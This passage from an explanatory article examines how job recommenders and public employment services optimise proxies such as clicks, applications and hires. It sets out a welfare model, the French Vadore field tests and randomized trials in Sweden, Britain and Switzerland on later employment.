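# Proxy objectives in the algorithmic steering of job seekers, and workers' long-run welfare

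## How algorithms steer job seekers and what they are built to maximize

Algorithmic steering of job seekers is the use of software to decide which vacancies people see and what job-search help they get. It is used by commercial job boards such as Indeed and LinkedIn and by many public employment services, the government agencies that register unemployed people, pay or supervise their benefits, and help them find work. On commercial boards, it has become the usual way people reach a job advertisement. Indeed (2025) reported that nearly 70% of applications to its paid advertisements come from AI recommendations or employers' own outreach. In May 2026, the chief executive of its parent company said 70% of applications come through AI recommendations and AI tools, according to HR Dive.

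Workers care about match quality, or how well a job suits them, as measured by pay, job duration, use of skills, hours and satisfaction. Most of this becomes visible only over years, so the software usually maximizes a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. Common proxies are clicks, applications and hires.

Steering takes three forms. A job recommender scores vacancies, occupations or firms for a job seeker and shows the highest-scoring ones, affecting what options the person knows about. Allocation rules determine who gets a training course, more of a caseworker's time or closer supervision. Many services base these rules on profiling, which predicts a job seeker's chance of finding work or staying unemployed. Managers also steer job seekers indirectly by setting numerical incentives for caseworkers and private contractors, such as a monthly placement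 target or a fee for each person placed. These incentives can shape the advice a job seeker gets as much as any ranking does.

### One job seeker's path

Suppose a warehouse clerk in Lyon loses her job and registers with France Travail, the French public employment service. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests recommenders on the service's records, and its description lets us trace how a case like hers would appear in the data.

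When a job seeker registers, she states the lowest wage she would accept, the longest commute she would tolerate, and the occupation, contract type and hours she wants. The service also holds her experience, skills and past spells of unemployment. These entries leave out the trade-offs she would make, such as how much pay she would give up for regular shifts.

In many countries, the next step is a profiling score. It might put the job seeker's chance of still being out of work in a year at 40%, but it doesn't show whether a course or a caseworker would lower that chance.

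Then she opens a list of recommended vacancies, and the service logs her clicks. The log doesn't include her reasons for clicking or how she would have reacted to vacancies the ranking never showed her.

The French data cover three channels: applications a job seeker sends on the platform, matches that firms initiate, and applications that caseworkers suggest. They don't include an application she sends directly to a cousin's employer.

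Caseworkers record whether a hire follows, but they can miss hires made outside the service. Bied and colleagues filled part of this gap with the declarations French employers file for every hire, but only where they could link a hire to an identifiable vacancy posted with the service.

A job seeker might take a four-month contract that pays less than her old job, or a permanent job with a route to supervisor. The vacancy record includes the posted wage and contract type, but each job counts as one hire in the outcome data. The recommender's training data end at the hire, so they leave out her raises over the next five years, any second spell of unemployment, and the skills she uses or loses. Tax and social insurance files may hold some of this information.

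### What the systems maximize

Bied and colleagues compiled the target variables of a range of recommenders, meaning the outcomes each system's designers chose to predict or match. The table gives the main entries, and those for LinkedIn and Indeed are based on papers from 2022.

| System | What it recommends | Target variable |
|---|---|---|
| CareerBuilder | Vacancies | Applications |
| LinkedIn | Vacancies | Applications, "saves" |
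| Indeed | Vacancies | Clicks, applications |
| Xing (2017 competition) | Vacancies | Impressions, clicks |
| Swedish public employment service | Vacancies | Clicks |
| Danish public employment service | Occupations | Hires |
| French public employment service | Firms | Hires |
| Dutch public employment service | Occupations | Hires |
| Swiss public employment service | Occupations | Fit with a skills profile |

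The job boards predict what people do on the board. Most of the public employment services predict whether people get hired, but Sweden's recommender learned from clicks, and Switzerland's compared occupations with a person's skills.

The French team's first system was trained on hires, but as Bied and colleagues point out, this does not directly maximize the rate at which people return to work. For each job seeker who found work, the training data treated the vacancy that led to the hire as the right answer and a sample of other vacancies as wrong ones. Training adjusted the scores until the right answer scored higher than the others by a margin. The result is a good guess at which job a similar person ends up in.

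France Travail's existing matching tool compares a person's declared wishes and qualifications with each vacancy and adds up the agreement using fixed weights. It has no target variable. In the researchers' version, which keeps the service's weights, occupation and skills count for 0.332 each, the wage for 0.066, and the type and length of contract for 0.003. The score is supposed to represent what the worker wants, but it gives pay a fifth of the weight of skills and gives almost no weight to whether the job is permanent.

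In this case, the choice between the two rankings greatly changes what people see. On average, the top vacancy in the hire-based ranking came 2,027th in the ranking by declared wishes, and the top vacancy in the wish-based ranking came 4,403rd in the hire-based one.

*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn model trained to separate jobs a member applied to from those the member skipped or dismissed. LinkedIn's engineers prefer applications to clicks because people usually weigh their qualifications and career prospects before applying, whereas a click may show only passing interest. When they tested the system on the site, applications rose by 1.5%, and "successful" search sessions, in which the user applied, saved a job or created an alert, rose by 1%. For one product, offered to paying members, the engineers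 look past the application and train on whether a recruiter gets in touch afterwards.

*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer job search that combines relevance with engagement. For relevance, a language model grades how well each vacancy answers the query, following LinkedIn's own product policy. For engagement, a second model learns to predict five actions, which the engineers weighted in training: 0.4 for a click, 0.4 for an application, 0.1 for a dismissal, and 0.05 each for shortlisting a job and for marking it a bad fit. The five actions do not include getting hired, and none of them measures pay. A smaller model learns from both models and reorders the top 250 results. After the launch, poor matches among the top ten job results fell by 47%, a real gain for job seekers. LinkedIn also credits its new search, which covers searches for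 people as well as jobs, with a rise of over 1.2% in daily active users.

Indeed, by contrast, says it aims for hires. Its chief revenue officer, Maggie Hulce, told employers in September 2025 that hires were "our ultimate measure of success", and a May 2026 press release described products built to drive hiring outcomes, "not just clicks or applications". Indeed is better placed than most job boards to pursue this goal because its software connects to more than 350 applicant-tracking systems. But these are statements to customers and investors about goals, and a ranking formula can include other factors. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), Indeed displays job advertisements based on what employers pay, as well as relevance and activity on the site. According to ERE's *Indeed's search experience is creating an opening*, an Indeed representative told one employer that the more expensive "premium"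 advertisements reach the top three results twice as often as standard paid ones. Indeed's parent company, Recruit Holdings, reported on its *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that average revenue per US job posting had risen 35% in a year. Recruit's chief executive argued on the same call that faster hiring benefits everyone, because job seekers get earlier interviews and find a job sooner. That is a serious benefit for someone with rent due, but it doesn't ensure that the job pays well or lasts.

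AI job-search assistants are newer, and their makers judge them by similar measures. Indeed's assistant, Career Scout, suggests jobs and career paths and helps users prepare for interviews. Indeed reports that 84% of users find the suggestions valuable, that finding and applying to relevant jobs is seven times faster, and that users are 38% more likely to get hired. Dreamwork, a start-up that ERE profiled, compares a person's résumé with the vacancies in its database and ranks them by estimated fit. Its founder wants no advertisements or sponsored results in that list. Paying users can have an automated agent submit an application after they review it.

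Academic work on matching markets also uses proxies for welfare. *MODE*, a recommender paper from August 2026, defines "social welfare" as the expected number of matches, so a match to a bad job counts as much as a match to a good one.

### Treatment effects and randomization

Indeed's 38% figure for Career Scout, like every claim of this kind, may partly reflect who chose to use the assistant. People who try it may be searching harder than people who ignore it, or may have had better prospects from the start. The assistant's treatment effect on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's outcome with the assistant and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

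Random assignment avoids this problem for averages. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, then motivation, skill, luck and everything else that existed before the toss have the same distribution in both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The average outcome in the group without the assistant therefore estimates what the other group's average would have been without it. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), without anyone having to identify or measure the traits that could bias the comparison. This requires that one person's assignment does not change another's outcome, which is a strong assumption when people compete for the same vacancies.

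Technology companies call such comparisons A/B tests. In one, Indeed compared its usual job invitations with invitations in which a language model explained why the job suited the person. With the explanations, people started at least 20% more applications, and success later in the hiring process rose by at least 13%. This is better evidence than the Career Scout figure because it compares two versions of a message instead of two kinds of people.

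Bied and colleagues randomly assigned 18,947 French job seekers in 2022, and 30,973 in 2023, to job lists from different algorithms. Because every group received a list, the experiment can show which algorithm does better than another, but not whether getting a list is better than getting none. Similarly, a randomized test that measures only clicks can identify only an effect on clicks, even if it is flawless.

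### Why designers settle for proxies

The reasons are mostly practical, and they are good ones.

The first reason to use a proxy is speed. Liu and colleagues ran their tests at LinkedIn for between two and twelve weeks. By the time a test had tracked five years of earnings, the company would have long since replaced the software being tested, and the labour market would have changed too.

Rarer outcomes also require larger samples to test. Suppose an outcome happens to 10% of people and a designer wants to detect a 5% relative improvement, from 10% to 10.5%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect), this takes about 57,000 people in each group. If the outcome happens to only 1% of people, it takes about 620,000. Outcomes become rarer at each step from click to application to hire. At LinkedIn, applications are 16 times rarer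 than skips or clicks. The French data cover more than 1.1 million search sessions and 75,744 hires, or roughly one hire for every fifteen sessions. Training a model also takes many examples. Liu and colleagues had about a billion for their job model from six weeks of activity, which they could not have collected if only hires counted.

The third reason is that data on long-run outcomes are hard to get. A job board often can't track an applicant once she leaves for the employer's website, and even an employer that reports its hires back has little reason to report who was still there three years later. Public employment services are in a better position because the state usually holds earnings records. To use them, though, the services have to link files that different agencies keep for different purposes, and wait until enough time has passed to measure long-run earnings.

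Maximizing hires can also be defended on its merits, because most job seekers want to be hired. Wages, experience and references all begin with getting a job, and long unemployment is harmful in itself. The disagreement is about what else job seekers want and how often that conflicts with maximizing hires.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People often cite it against any proxy, which confuses two problems that need different fixes.

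Some proxies are incomplete from the start. A hire doesn't show how long the job will last, so counting hires can mislead even when nobody games the measure. The fix is to add the missing information, such as a prediction of pay or job duration.

Other proxies start out informative but become less so because people respond to the reward. Applications may be one of them. Indeed's *Fixing the Broken Job Seeker Experience* set out a plan to move employers in 2023 from paying per click to paying per started or completed application, which gave Indeed a direct financial interest in the number of applications. Hulce said in 2025 that almost 75% of job seekers never hear back after applying, that they respond by applying to more jobs, and that AI tools for mass applications were making this worse. LinkedIn's case for training on applications was that people think before they apply. That holds less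 well when an agent fills in the form and the user only reviews it quickly.

An analyst can find an incomplete proxy in old data by linking past hires to later earnings and measuring how weakly the two are correlated. A proxy starts to decay only after it is rewarded, so data from before then cannot show the decay. To detect it, the analyst has to measure the same relationship repeatedly, for instance by checking whether an application sent this year predicts a hire as well as one sent three years ago.

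## Why clicks, applications and hires do not measure what a worker gains

Clicks, applications and hires record what a job seeker did and what an employer decided. A recommender meant to serve job seekers needs to know how much better off each vacancy would make them, and no log contains that. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) gave this name to the difficulty of inferring what benefits people from what they do.

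Their illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what a household eats and reorders to match. The milk never runs out. But the owner can't resist Doritos, so she had been buying only small bags to limit how much she ate. The pantry's records show small bags emptying fast, so it orders large ones, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to. Another year of records wouldn't help, because it would only improve the prediction of what she eats, which was already good.

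Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it can help to have a theory of how wants turn into behaviour, and to measure several behaviours that take different amounts of thought. They cite an audit of Facebook's news feed, which learns from quick reactions. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although the same users said in a survey that they valued those posts equally. The audit did not find this pattern in friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. On a job board, applying takes more thought than clicking, which was also LinkedIn's argument for training on applications. Another remedy is to ask a small sample of users what they want and use their answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour.

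A score that combines several kinds of behaviour still measures behaviour, not what a worker gains. LinkedIn's search model, for example, combines five actions with chosen weights.

Clicks can rise even as workers become worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people whose impulses differ from their considered preferences. In the model, changes to a platform's content that raise engagement can either raise or lower well-being.

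Bied and colleagues show that what job seekers do can differ from what benefits them, even when they have no impulses to resist and make no mistakes. The problem therefore remains even if applications are deliberate. Applying takes effort, and economists have long treated deliberate choices as the best available evidence of what people want, so it is reasonable to object to worries about impulse, but that objection does not address this finding.

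### The decision to apply

Take the warehouse clerk in Lyon again, and suppose she comes across vacancies one at a time. For each one, the model uses the following quantities:

- U, the monthly benefit of the job to a person like her, covering pay, commute, hours and everything else (in euros here, for convenience)
- ε, her personal taste for this particular job, which she knows and the recommender doesn't
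- p, the hiring probability, meaning the chance that an application leads to a hire
- k, the cost of applying, and R, the cost of a rejection, which is mostly disappointment

If she doesn't apply, she goes on searching, and continued search has a value V₀. If she gets the job, her gain over continued search is

(U + ε − rV₀) / (r + q)

where r is the monthly rate at which she discounts the future and q is the monthly rate at which jobs end. The term rV₀ is the value of searching per month, so the top line is her monthly gain. Dividing by r + q adds up that gain over the life of the job. If q is 2% and r is 0.5%, a gain of €100 a month is worth €4,000 in total.

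An application brings this gain with probability p. It costs k for certain, and R with probability 1 − p. She should therefore apply when

p × (U + ε − rV₀) / (r + q) − (1 − p) × R − k > 0

Multiplying by r + q, dividing by p and rearranging gives a simple rule. She applies if U + ε is above her reservation utility, the least a job must offer to be worth an application:

U_res = rV₀ − R′ + (k′ + R′) / p

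Here k′ and R′ are the two costs multiplied by r + q, which converts them to monthly amounts. Because of the last term, she requires more from a job she is less likely to get. Suppose an application and a rejection together cost her the equivalent of €80 in time and disappointment, or €2 in monthly terms. The last term is then €40 at a 5% chance of being hired and €100 at a 2% chance, so the job with the worse odds has to be worth €60 a month more for her to apply.

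The recommender can't observe ε, so it can only predict how likely she is to apply. Call the gap U − U_res the surplus, Δ. If tastes follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal one) with spread σ, the application probability is

p_a = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

When Δ is zero, half of the people like her apply.

The remaining step is to value the vacancy itself. For a given taste ε, showing it to her is worth p × (Δ + ε) if she applies, and nothing if she doesn't. Averaging over all possible tastes gives

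Γ = σ × p × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) = σ × p × [−log(1 − p_a)]

The two forms are equal because 1 − p_a equals 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ)). Γ is the vacancy's expected surplus, the gain over continued search weighted by the chances of applying and getting hired. Since σ is the same for every vacancy, it does not affect the ranking, which depends only on two probabilities. An employment service can estimate both from its own records without measuring utility.

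In the model, the value of being unemployed equals benefit income plus a term proportional to the average Γ of the vacancies the person meets. Replacing a vacancy with one that has a higher Γ always raises this average, so the best list of ten vacancies is the ten with the highest Γ.

### What an application and a hire leave out

The formula splits into three factors:

Γ = σ × p × p_a × m, where m = −log(1 − p_a) / p_a

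The product σ × m is the average gain from a hire for a worker who chose to apply. The factor m is close to 1 when hardly anyone applies, 1.39 when half of people apply, and 2.56 when 90% do. It rises because a job that nearly everyone wants is usually well above the threshold.

An application shows only that Δ + ε was above zero, so that applying was worth the trouble. It doesn't show how far above zero, and it shows little about the chance of success. Two vacancies with the same surplus attract the same share of applicants, even if an application succeeds 30% of the time at one and 1% at the other. Showing a worker the first is then worth thirty times as much.

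Her chance of success, p, affects her decision only because applying and being rejected are burdensome. If neither were, p would drop out of the rule, and she would apply to any job better than continued search, however poor her chances. So the easier it is to apply, the less an application indicates about whether it will succeed.

Counting hires takes the odds into account again, but it leaves out m. A job she was barely willing to take and a job she would have moved house for each count as one hire.

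### Four jobs and four rankings

Suppose a recommender has one place left on the clerk's list and four vacancies to choose from. The numbers are invented, and σ is set to 1.

| Job | Hiring probability (p) | Application probability (p_a) | Joint hiring probability (p × p_a) | Expected surplus (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | **0.0139** |
| B | 0.05 | 0.22 | **0.0110** | 0.0124 |
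| C | **0.30** | 0.03 | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| D | 0.01 | **0.70** | 0.0070 | 0.0120 |

A system trained to maximize applications shows her D, a very popular job that almost nobody gets. Ranking by hiring chance puts C first, although only 3% of people like her would apply to it. Ranking by the joint hiring probability, the chance that she both applies and gets the job, puts B first. Ranking by the model's own value puts A first.

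Showing B instead of A loses about 10% of the expected surplus, showing D loses 13%, and showing C loses 34%. B is the most likely to lead to a hire, but a hire at A is worth 1.39 on average, compared with 1.13 at B, so A has the higher expected surplus.

These application probabilities are far higher than any in the French data, where people apply to fewer than one in a hundred of the vacancies they are shown. Dividing all four by 100 removes the disagreement between the last two columns, because job B then has both the highest joint hiring probability and the highest expected surplus (1.10 per 10,000, against 1.00 for A). The case for simple targets therefore depends heavily on application rates being this low.

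### What the French records showed

Before any field test, the French team used past data to compare its hiring-based ranking with the wish-based one that imitates France Travail's matching tool. In *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021) calculated that a typical job seeker would need 12 applications for an even chance of being hired with the hiring-based ranking, and 54 with the wish-based one.

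The hiring-based recommendations were the quicker route to a job, but they matched people's stated wishes less well, most often on wage and type of contract. The match worsened most for experienced workers, women and people who could not travel far. Ranking by the product of the two scores kept almost all of the gain in hiring chances and lost much less of what people had asked for.

Bied and colleagues compared the two rankings for 60,299 job seekers in transport and logistics, with 18,873 vacancies. For the median person, the vacancy ranked first by hiring chance was 381st by wishes, and the one ranked first by wishes was 3,093rd by hiring chance. (The averages given earlier are higher because the two rankings differ greatly for some people.) The median hiring chance was 6% for the vacancy ranked first by hiring chance and 2% for the one ranked first by wishes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their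 wish scores were 0.46 and 0.98 respectively.

None of this showed which list people would prefer. A high wish score might mean that the person would love the job, or that France Travail's weights were badly chosen.

### The first field test, March 2022

The researchers registered the trial as *Designing job recommendation algorithms for job seekers* (2022). The next month they emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 opened the survey and enrolled. Each participant got ten vacancies. Participants gave each of the first two a score out of ten, then saw three more, and could open another page for the last five.

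One of five algorithms, chosen at random, produced the list. Two used the pure rankings, and the other three combined them by keeping the quarter, half or three-quarters of candidate vacancies with the best hiring chances and then sorting those by the job seeker's wishes.

The wish-based list did worst, with an average vacancy rating of 4.2 and a click rate of about 4.2%. The half mixture did best on both measures, raising ratings by 0.24 points over the wish-based list and the click rate by 0.64 percentage points, or about 15%. The hiring-based list raised ratings by 0.15 points and the click rate by 0.46 percentage points. People applied to around half a percent of vacancies or less, with differences between lists too small to support firm conclusions, and the whole experiment produced three hires.

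Bied and colleagues take this as support for combining wishes with hiring chances. The evidence is solid that the half mixture beats a list based on wishes alone, but much weaker that it beats one based on hiring chances alone, because the paper's standard errors are large enough that those gaps in ratings and clicks could be due to chance.

### The second field test, June 2023

For the second test the team invited 150,000 people and enrolled 30,973. They retrained both original systems and added four more:

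- an application-based system, trained to predict which vacancies people apply to
- Vadore.2, which predicts hires but also takes in the application predictions and the separate parts of the wish score
- a half mixture of Vadore.2 and wishes
- XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that predicts hires without the neural network used in the original system

XGBoost was included to separate the effect of the target from the effect of the method. Both XGBoost and the original hiring-based system target hires, but they use different methods. Their estimated values were nearly the same, which suggests that the choice of target mattered more than the choice of method.

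The team also tried France Travail's real matching score on one group, but couldn't compare that group fairly with the others. The score's strict exclusions left 15% of people with no recommendations and about half with fewer than ten.

The table gives the main results. The first two columns of numbers come from what participants did, and the last three are estimates from the model.

| List | Average rating (0–10) | Applications (% of vacancies shown) | Joint hiring probability (per 10,000) | Expected surplus (per 10,000) | Share of the model's optimum |
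|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish-based | 4.94 | 0.31 | 0.320 | 0.323 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 5.34 | 0.53 | 0.820 | 0.825 | 61% |
| Hiring-based | 5.24 | 0.40 | 0.843 | 0.848 | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with wishes | 5.52 | 0.53 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 73% |
| Application-based | 5.74 | 0.69 | 1.109 | 1.116 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 5.58 | 0.60 | 1.214 | 1.221 | 91% |
| Model's optimum | – | – | 1.342 | 1.349 | 100% |

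People applied about twice as often from the Vadore.2 and application-based lists as from the wish-based one. (The paper's tables give two base rates for the wish-based list, 0.15% and 0.31%, but only the higher one fits the total of 1,752 applications.) The application-based list also got the best ratings and the most clicks, roughly as one would expect of a list trained to attract applications.

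Hires were again too rare to compare the lists reliably. The base rate on the wish-based list was 0.42 hires per 10,000 vacancies shown (the paper's text misprints this as per thousand), or roughly one hire in a group of about 2,000 people shown ten vacancies each. The rate for the mixture of Vadore.2 with wishes was more than three times as high, but the difference only just reaches the 10% significance level and rests on a few hires. Bied and colleagues say that detecting differences in hires would take samples several orders of magnitude larger.

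This test is also less protected against selective reporting, because Bied registered it in September 2025, more than two years after it ran (*Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers: Second Beta Test*, 2025).

### How the researchers estimated welfare

Because there were so few hires to compare, the team used the model to rank the lists. They randomly split the participants in half. In one half, they estimated the application probability from all the vacancies shown, and the hiring probability from the vacancies people had applied to. They then calculated Γ for every recommendation in the other half, and repeated this with 500 different splits. To find each person's optimal list, they picked the ten vacancies with the highest Γ from all those available to that person.

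By this measure, Vadore.2 delivered 3.8 times the expected surplus of the wish-based list. Compared with that list, an application to one of Vadore.2's vacancies was 4.3 times as likely to lead to a hire, and people were 2.7 times as likely to apply to vacancies on the application-based list. The paper's tables support these last two figures, but its text gives 3.2 and 1.7, apparently because it reports increases over the wish-based list as multiples.

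The estimates of hiring chances are uncertain because the published rates imply only about thirty hires in the whole test, or fifteen in each half. In the raw data, about 1% of applications from the Vadore.2 list led to a hire, compared with 2.2% for the application-based list, even though Vadore.2 has the best modelled hiring chances of any list tested. With so few hires, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it means that Vadore.2's top ranking is based on the model rather than on observed hires.

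The researchers tested whether people behave as the model assumes. They pooled both experiments and used the random assignment of lists to isolate how the wish score and hiring chances each affect applications. Applications rose with both, and applicants seem to care a great deal about their odds. The researchers estimate that raising the hiring chance from 2% to 6% would make up for losing between half and four-fifths of the full wish scale.

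This method assumes that the choice of algorithm affects applications only through those two scores. That is doubtful for the application-based list, which ranks jobs higher for any feature that makes people apply, including features that neither score measures.

### The case for simple targets

The strongest result in favour of simple targets is that joint hiring probability and expected surplus differ by less than 1% for every list in the table and put all six systems in the same order. When p_a is 0.6%, m is 1.003, so multiplying by m changes almost nothing. Under French conditions, a service that ranked vacancies by the chance that its recommendation leads to a hire would come very close to the model's best list.

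The application-based system also did well, reaching 83% of the optimum and coming within 9% of Vadore.2, even though it ignored hiring chances. A designer with plenty of application data and few recorded hires could defend using it. Bied and colleagues call the practical loss from the inversion problem "modest" in this setting.

Even a system trained only on hires can miss the good target, which is the product p × p_a. The original hiring-based system also learned from hires, but it reached only 63%. It didn't account well for whether someone shown a job would apply.

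Part of the good result also comes from the assumed distribution of tastes. When very few people apply for a job, those applicants like it unusually strongly. Under a logistic distribution, applicants' average gain is nearly the same however few apply, so every hire is worth about the same. Under a normal distribution, a hire would be worth about 22% more at an application probability of 1% than at 0.1%. The experiments can't establish which distribution is right. But 22% is small compared with the differences in hiring chances between vacancies, so the product would probably remain a good guide.

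How far the result generalizes is less certain. Bied and colleagues warn that rankings based on applications could do much worse wherever recommendations strongly affect whether people apply. In the four-job example, where application probabilities reach 70%, the top job in the application-based ranking had a 1% chance of success.

### What applications cannot reveal about welfare

The welfare estimates assume that applicants know their own chances of being hired, but surveys of French job seekers suggest that many don't. When applying for a job in their target occupation, job seekers classed as pessimists put their chance of an offer at 21% on average, and those classed as optimists put it at 31% (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026, *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*). In the 2019 records that Bied and colleagues used, about 4% of applications led to a hire (3,469 of 79,097). The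 comparison is rough because the records miss some hires and people turn down some offers, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Job seekers are also commonly overconfident about their search as a whole. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance*, surveyed nearly 25,000 job seekers over several waves and found that they overestimated their chances of finding work within three months by 24 percentage points on average. Optimists put their chances at 59%, but 31% of them found work in that time. Pessimists put theirs at 16%, and 19% found work. People who were too hopeful about offers also tended to be too hopeful about pay.

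An application is weaker evidence of a gain when the worker misjudges her chance of being hired. If the clerk thinks her chance is 25% when it is really 5%, the last term of her reservation utility is €8 when it should be €40. She will apply to jobs that fall as much as €32 a month short of being worth the effort. Her application then shows only that she thought applying was worthwhile. Bied and colleagues consider job seekers who are wrong about which vacancies exist, but still assume that a person looking at a vacancy knows her odds.

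Judging lists this way is also somewhat circular. The optimum is by definition the list that scores highest on the estimated Γ, so no real list could beat it, and "91% of the optimum" means 91% of the highest estimated score. If people often apply to jobs they later regret, the measure counts those applications as gains. Detecting the error would require later information, such as how long people stayed in the job or what they said about it after a year.

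### Limits of the model and the tests

The model assumes that a job provides the same benefit every month until it ends, and that all jobs end at the same rate. If the chances of being hired are equal, it therefore assigns the same value to a four-month contract and a permanent post with the same monthly benefit. Applicants who can see the difference may apply more often to the permanent post, which would raise its estimated value somewhat. The model leaves out what applicants can't foresee, such as a firm promoting from within or a warehouse about to close. Adding job duration and later pay would require data on what happens after the hire.

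The main version of the model also assumes that good recommendations don't change which jobs the clerk will accept. In an extension by Bied and colleagues, she expects better vacancies to come and becomes choosier. She is still better off than without the list, though by less than in the main version, and fewer of the recommended vacancies lead to a hire. A count of early hires would not capture the part of her benefit that comes from getting a better job later rather than a job sooner.

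Every participant in the field tests got a list of recommendations, so the tests can't show that recommendations helped anyone find work. About a fifth of the people invited responded to the single email and took part, and they may be keener or more comfortable online than the rest.

Finally, the model ranks vacancies for each person separately, as if nobody else were applying. If a system sends hundreds of people to the same vacancy, each person's chance of being hired falls below the figure used to rank the vacancy. Methods such as optimal transport can spread recommendations across vacancies, but neither field test used them.

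A larger trial is meant to fill some of these gaps. According to the project's website, Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, the researchers divide job seekers into small local markets and vary the share in each market who get weekly recommendations. About 90% get them in some markets, 25% in others, and nobody in the control markets. In a further set of markets, 25% get recommendations from France Travail's existing system. Nathan (2025) registered the trial in March 2025 as *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*, and lists displacement, where one job seeker's gain comes at another's expense, among the effects it will measure.

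## What experiments show about recommendations and later employment

Everyone in the French field tests received a list, so the tests could not show whether recommendations lead to work at all. Researchers have tested this more directly in trials in Sweden, Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and France, with results ranging from no detectable effect to sizeable gains in work and earnings.

How such a trial measures pay determines whether it can detect worse jobs. Average earnings across a whole group, counting people without work as zero, equal the share employed multiplied by the average pay of those employed. If employment rises by 5% and average earnings rise by only 3%, the people with jobs are earning about 2% less on average. Comparing only the wages of people who found work is riskier because recommendations can change who finds work. The employed people in each group may therefore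 differ, even though the original groups were assigned at random. For example, a recommender that helped early school leavers into their first jobs would lower the average wage among the employed without lowering anybody's pay.

### Sweden's click-trained recommender

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, ran the largest of these trials on Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, which carries almost every vacancy in the country. They trained their recommender on the previous 30 days of clicks. It assigned 128 numbers to each job seeker and each vacancy, fitted so that combining the two sets predicted whether that person would click on that vacancy. People who had clicked on the same advertisements got similar numbers, so each person saw vacancies that similar people had looked at. To limit crowding, the researchers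 excluded roughly the most popular 15% of vacancies.

The system used no data on pay, past jobs or hires. The service could link clicks to employment registers for research but, under the usual reading of data protection law, not in daily operations.

From April 2021 to March 2022, the researchers randomly selected half of 1.9 million users to see personal suggestions and half of 605,000 vacancies to be eligible to appear in those suggestions. They also had monthly earnings up to June 2022 for 245,566 users who had registered with the employment service. This gave them three to fourteen months of follow-up, depending on when a person entered the trial.

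People clicked on suggested vacancies 44% more often and applied to them 31% more often, but they applied less elsewhere, and their total applications didn't rise. In the comparison group, 60.6% had some earnings during the follow-up. The suggestions raised this share by 0.4 percentage points, or about 0.7%. Average monthly earnings rose by €7, or 0.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about €1.50 to a gain of €16.

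Part of this gain may reflect chance differences between the randomly assigned groups. Before the trial, people in the treatment group already earned about €9 a month more than people in the comparison group, which is as large as the later difference. When the researchers adjusted for earlier work, earnings and other traits, the employment effect fell slightly to 0.35 points, just significant at the 5% level, and the earnings effect fell to €5. The suggestions probably helped, but the effect is small and the evidence is not overwhelming.

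A later version of the paper, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot's *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, estimates the employment gain at 0.6% within six months. It also estimates that recommending a vacancy raises a person's chance of working at that workplace by 5%, down from 10% in the 2023 version.

The 31% increase in applications to the suggested jobs may have done so little for employment because the extra applications were less likely to succeed. In the 2023 averages, about 4.5% of applications to these vacancies led to a job when people had not seen them as suggestions, compared with about 1.6% of the extra applications that the suggestions prompted. The 1.6% figure is rough because it depends on small differences between groups, but it is what one would expect from a system that predicts interest and ignores the probability of being hired.

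The trial also provides some evidence on job quality. Among 27,567 hires at workplaces with vacancies on people's lists, monthly pay was 0.2% lower where the person had seen the suggestion, with an interval from 4.5% lower to 4.2% higher. By the end of the data, hires from displayed suggestions had lasted about 4.6 months on average, and other hires about 4.7 months. The researchers had no data on hours worked, so similar monthly pay could reflect a lower hourly wage combined with longer hours.

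### Occupational suggestions in Britain and Switzerland

A recommendation system trained on clicks mostly points people towards jobs like the ones they already look at. Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller designed a search tool that suggests occupations a person may not have considered. It suggests occupations that other workers have moved into from the same occupation, and occupations listed as needing similar skills.

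*Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2019) describes the first test, in which 300 job seekers came to a computer room in Edinburgh once a week for twelve weeks. Everyone used a standard search page for three weeks, and then half were offered the new one. Job interviews rose by 44% overall and doubled among people who had been searching narrowly. A footnote in the team's later paper mistakenly calls the 44% an effect on job finding. The researchers saw no sign of more people finding jobs, though the trial was too small to settle this. They also said a full assessment would have to check whether any extra jobs paid as well and lasted as long.

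Their next trial came closer to doing that. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, worked with a private contractor running a government programme in Greater Manchester. Four in five participants had been out of work for over a year, more than half had a disability, and about one in ten had never had a job. When someone in the treatment group entered a target occupation, the contractor's website added as many as ten related ones to the search. It also listed eighteen occupations that required no qualifications and had many vacancies.

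The team registered two primary outcomes in advance, both requiring more than being hired: finding a stable job, meaning one that lasts at least six months, and reaching £3,415 in total earnings. That amount is equivalent to working 16 hours a week at the minimum wage for six months.

Of 1,394 people randomized, 800 searched on the website at least once and so could have seen the suggestions. Among these 800:

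- 16% of the comparison group had found a stable job after ten months, and the share was about 3 to 5 points higher in the treatment group.
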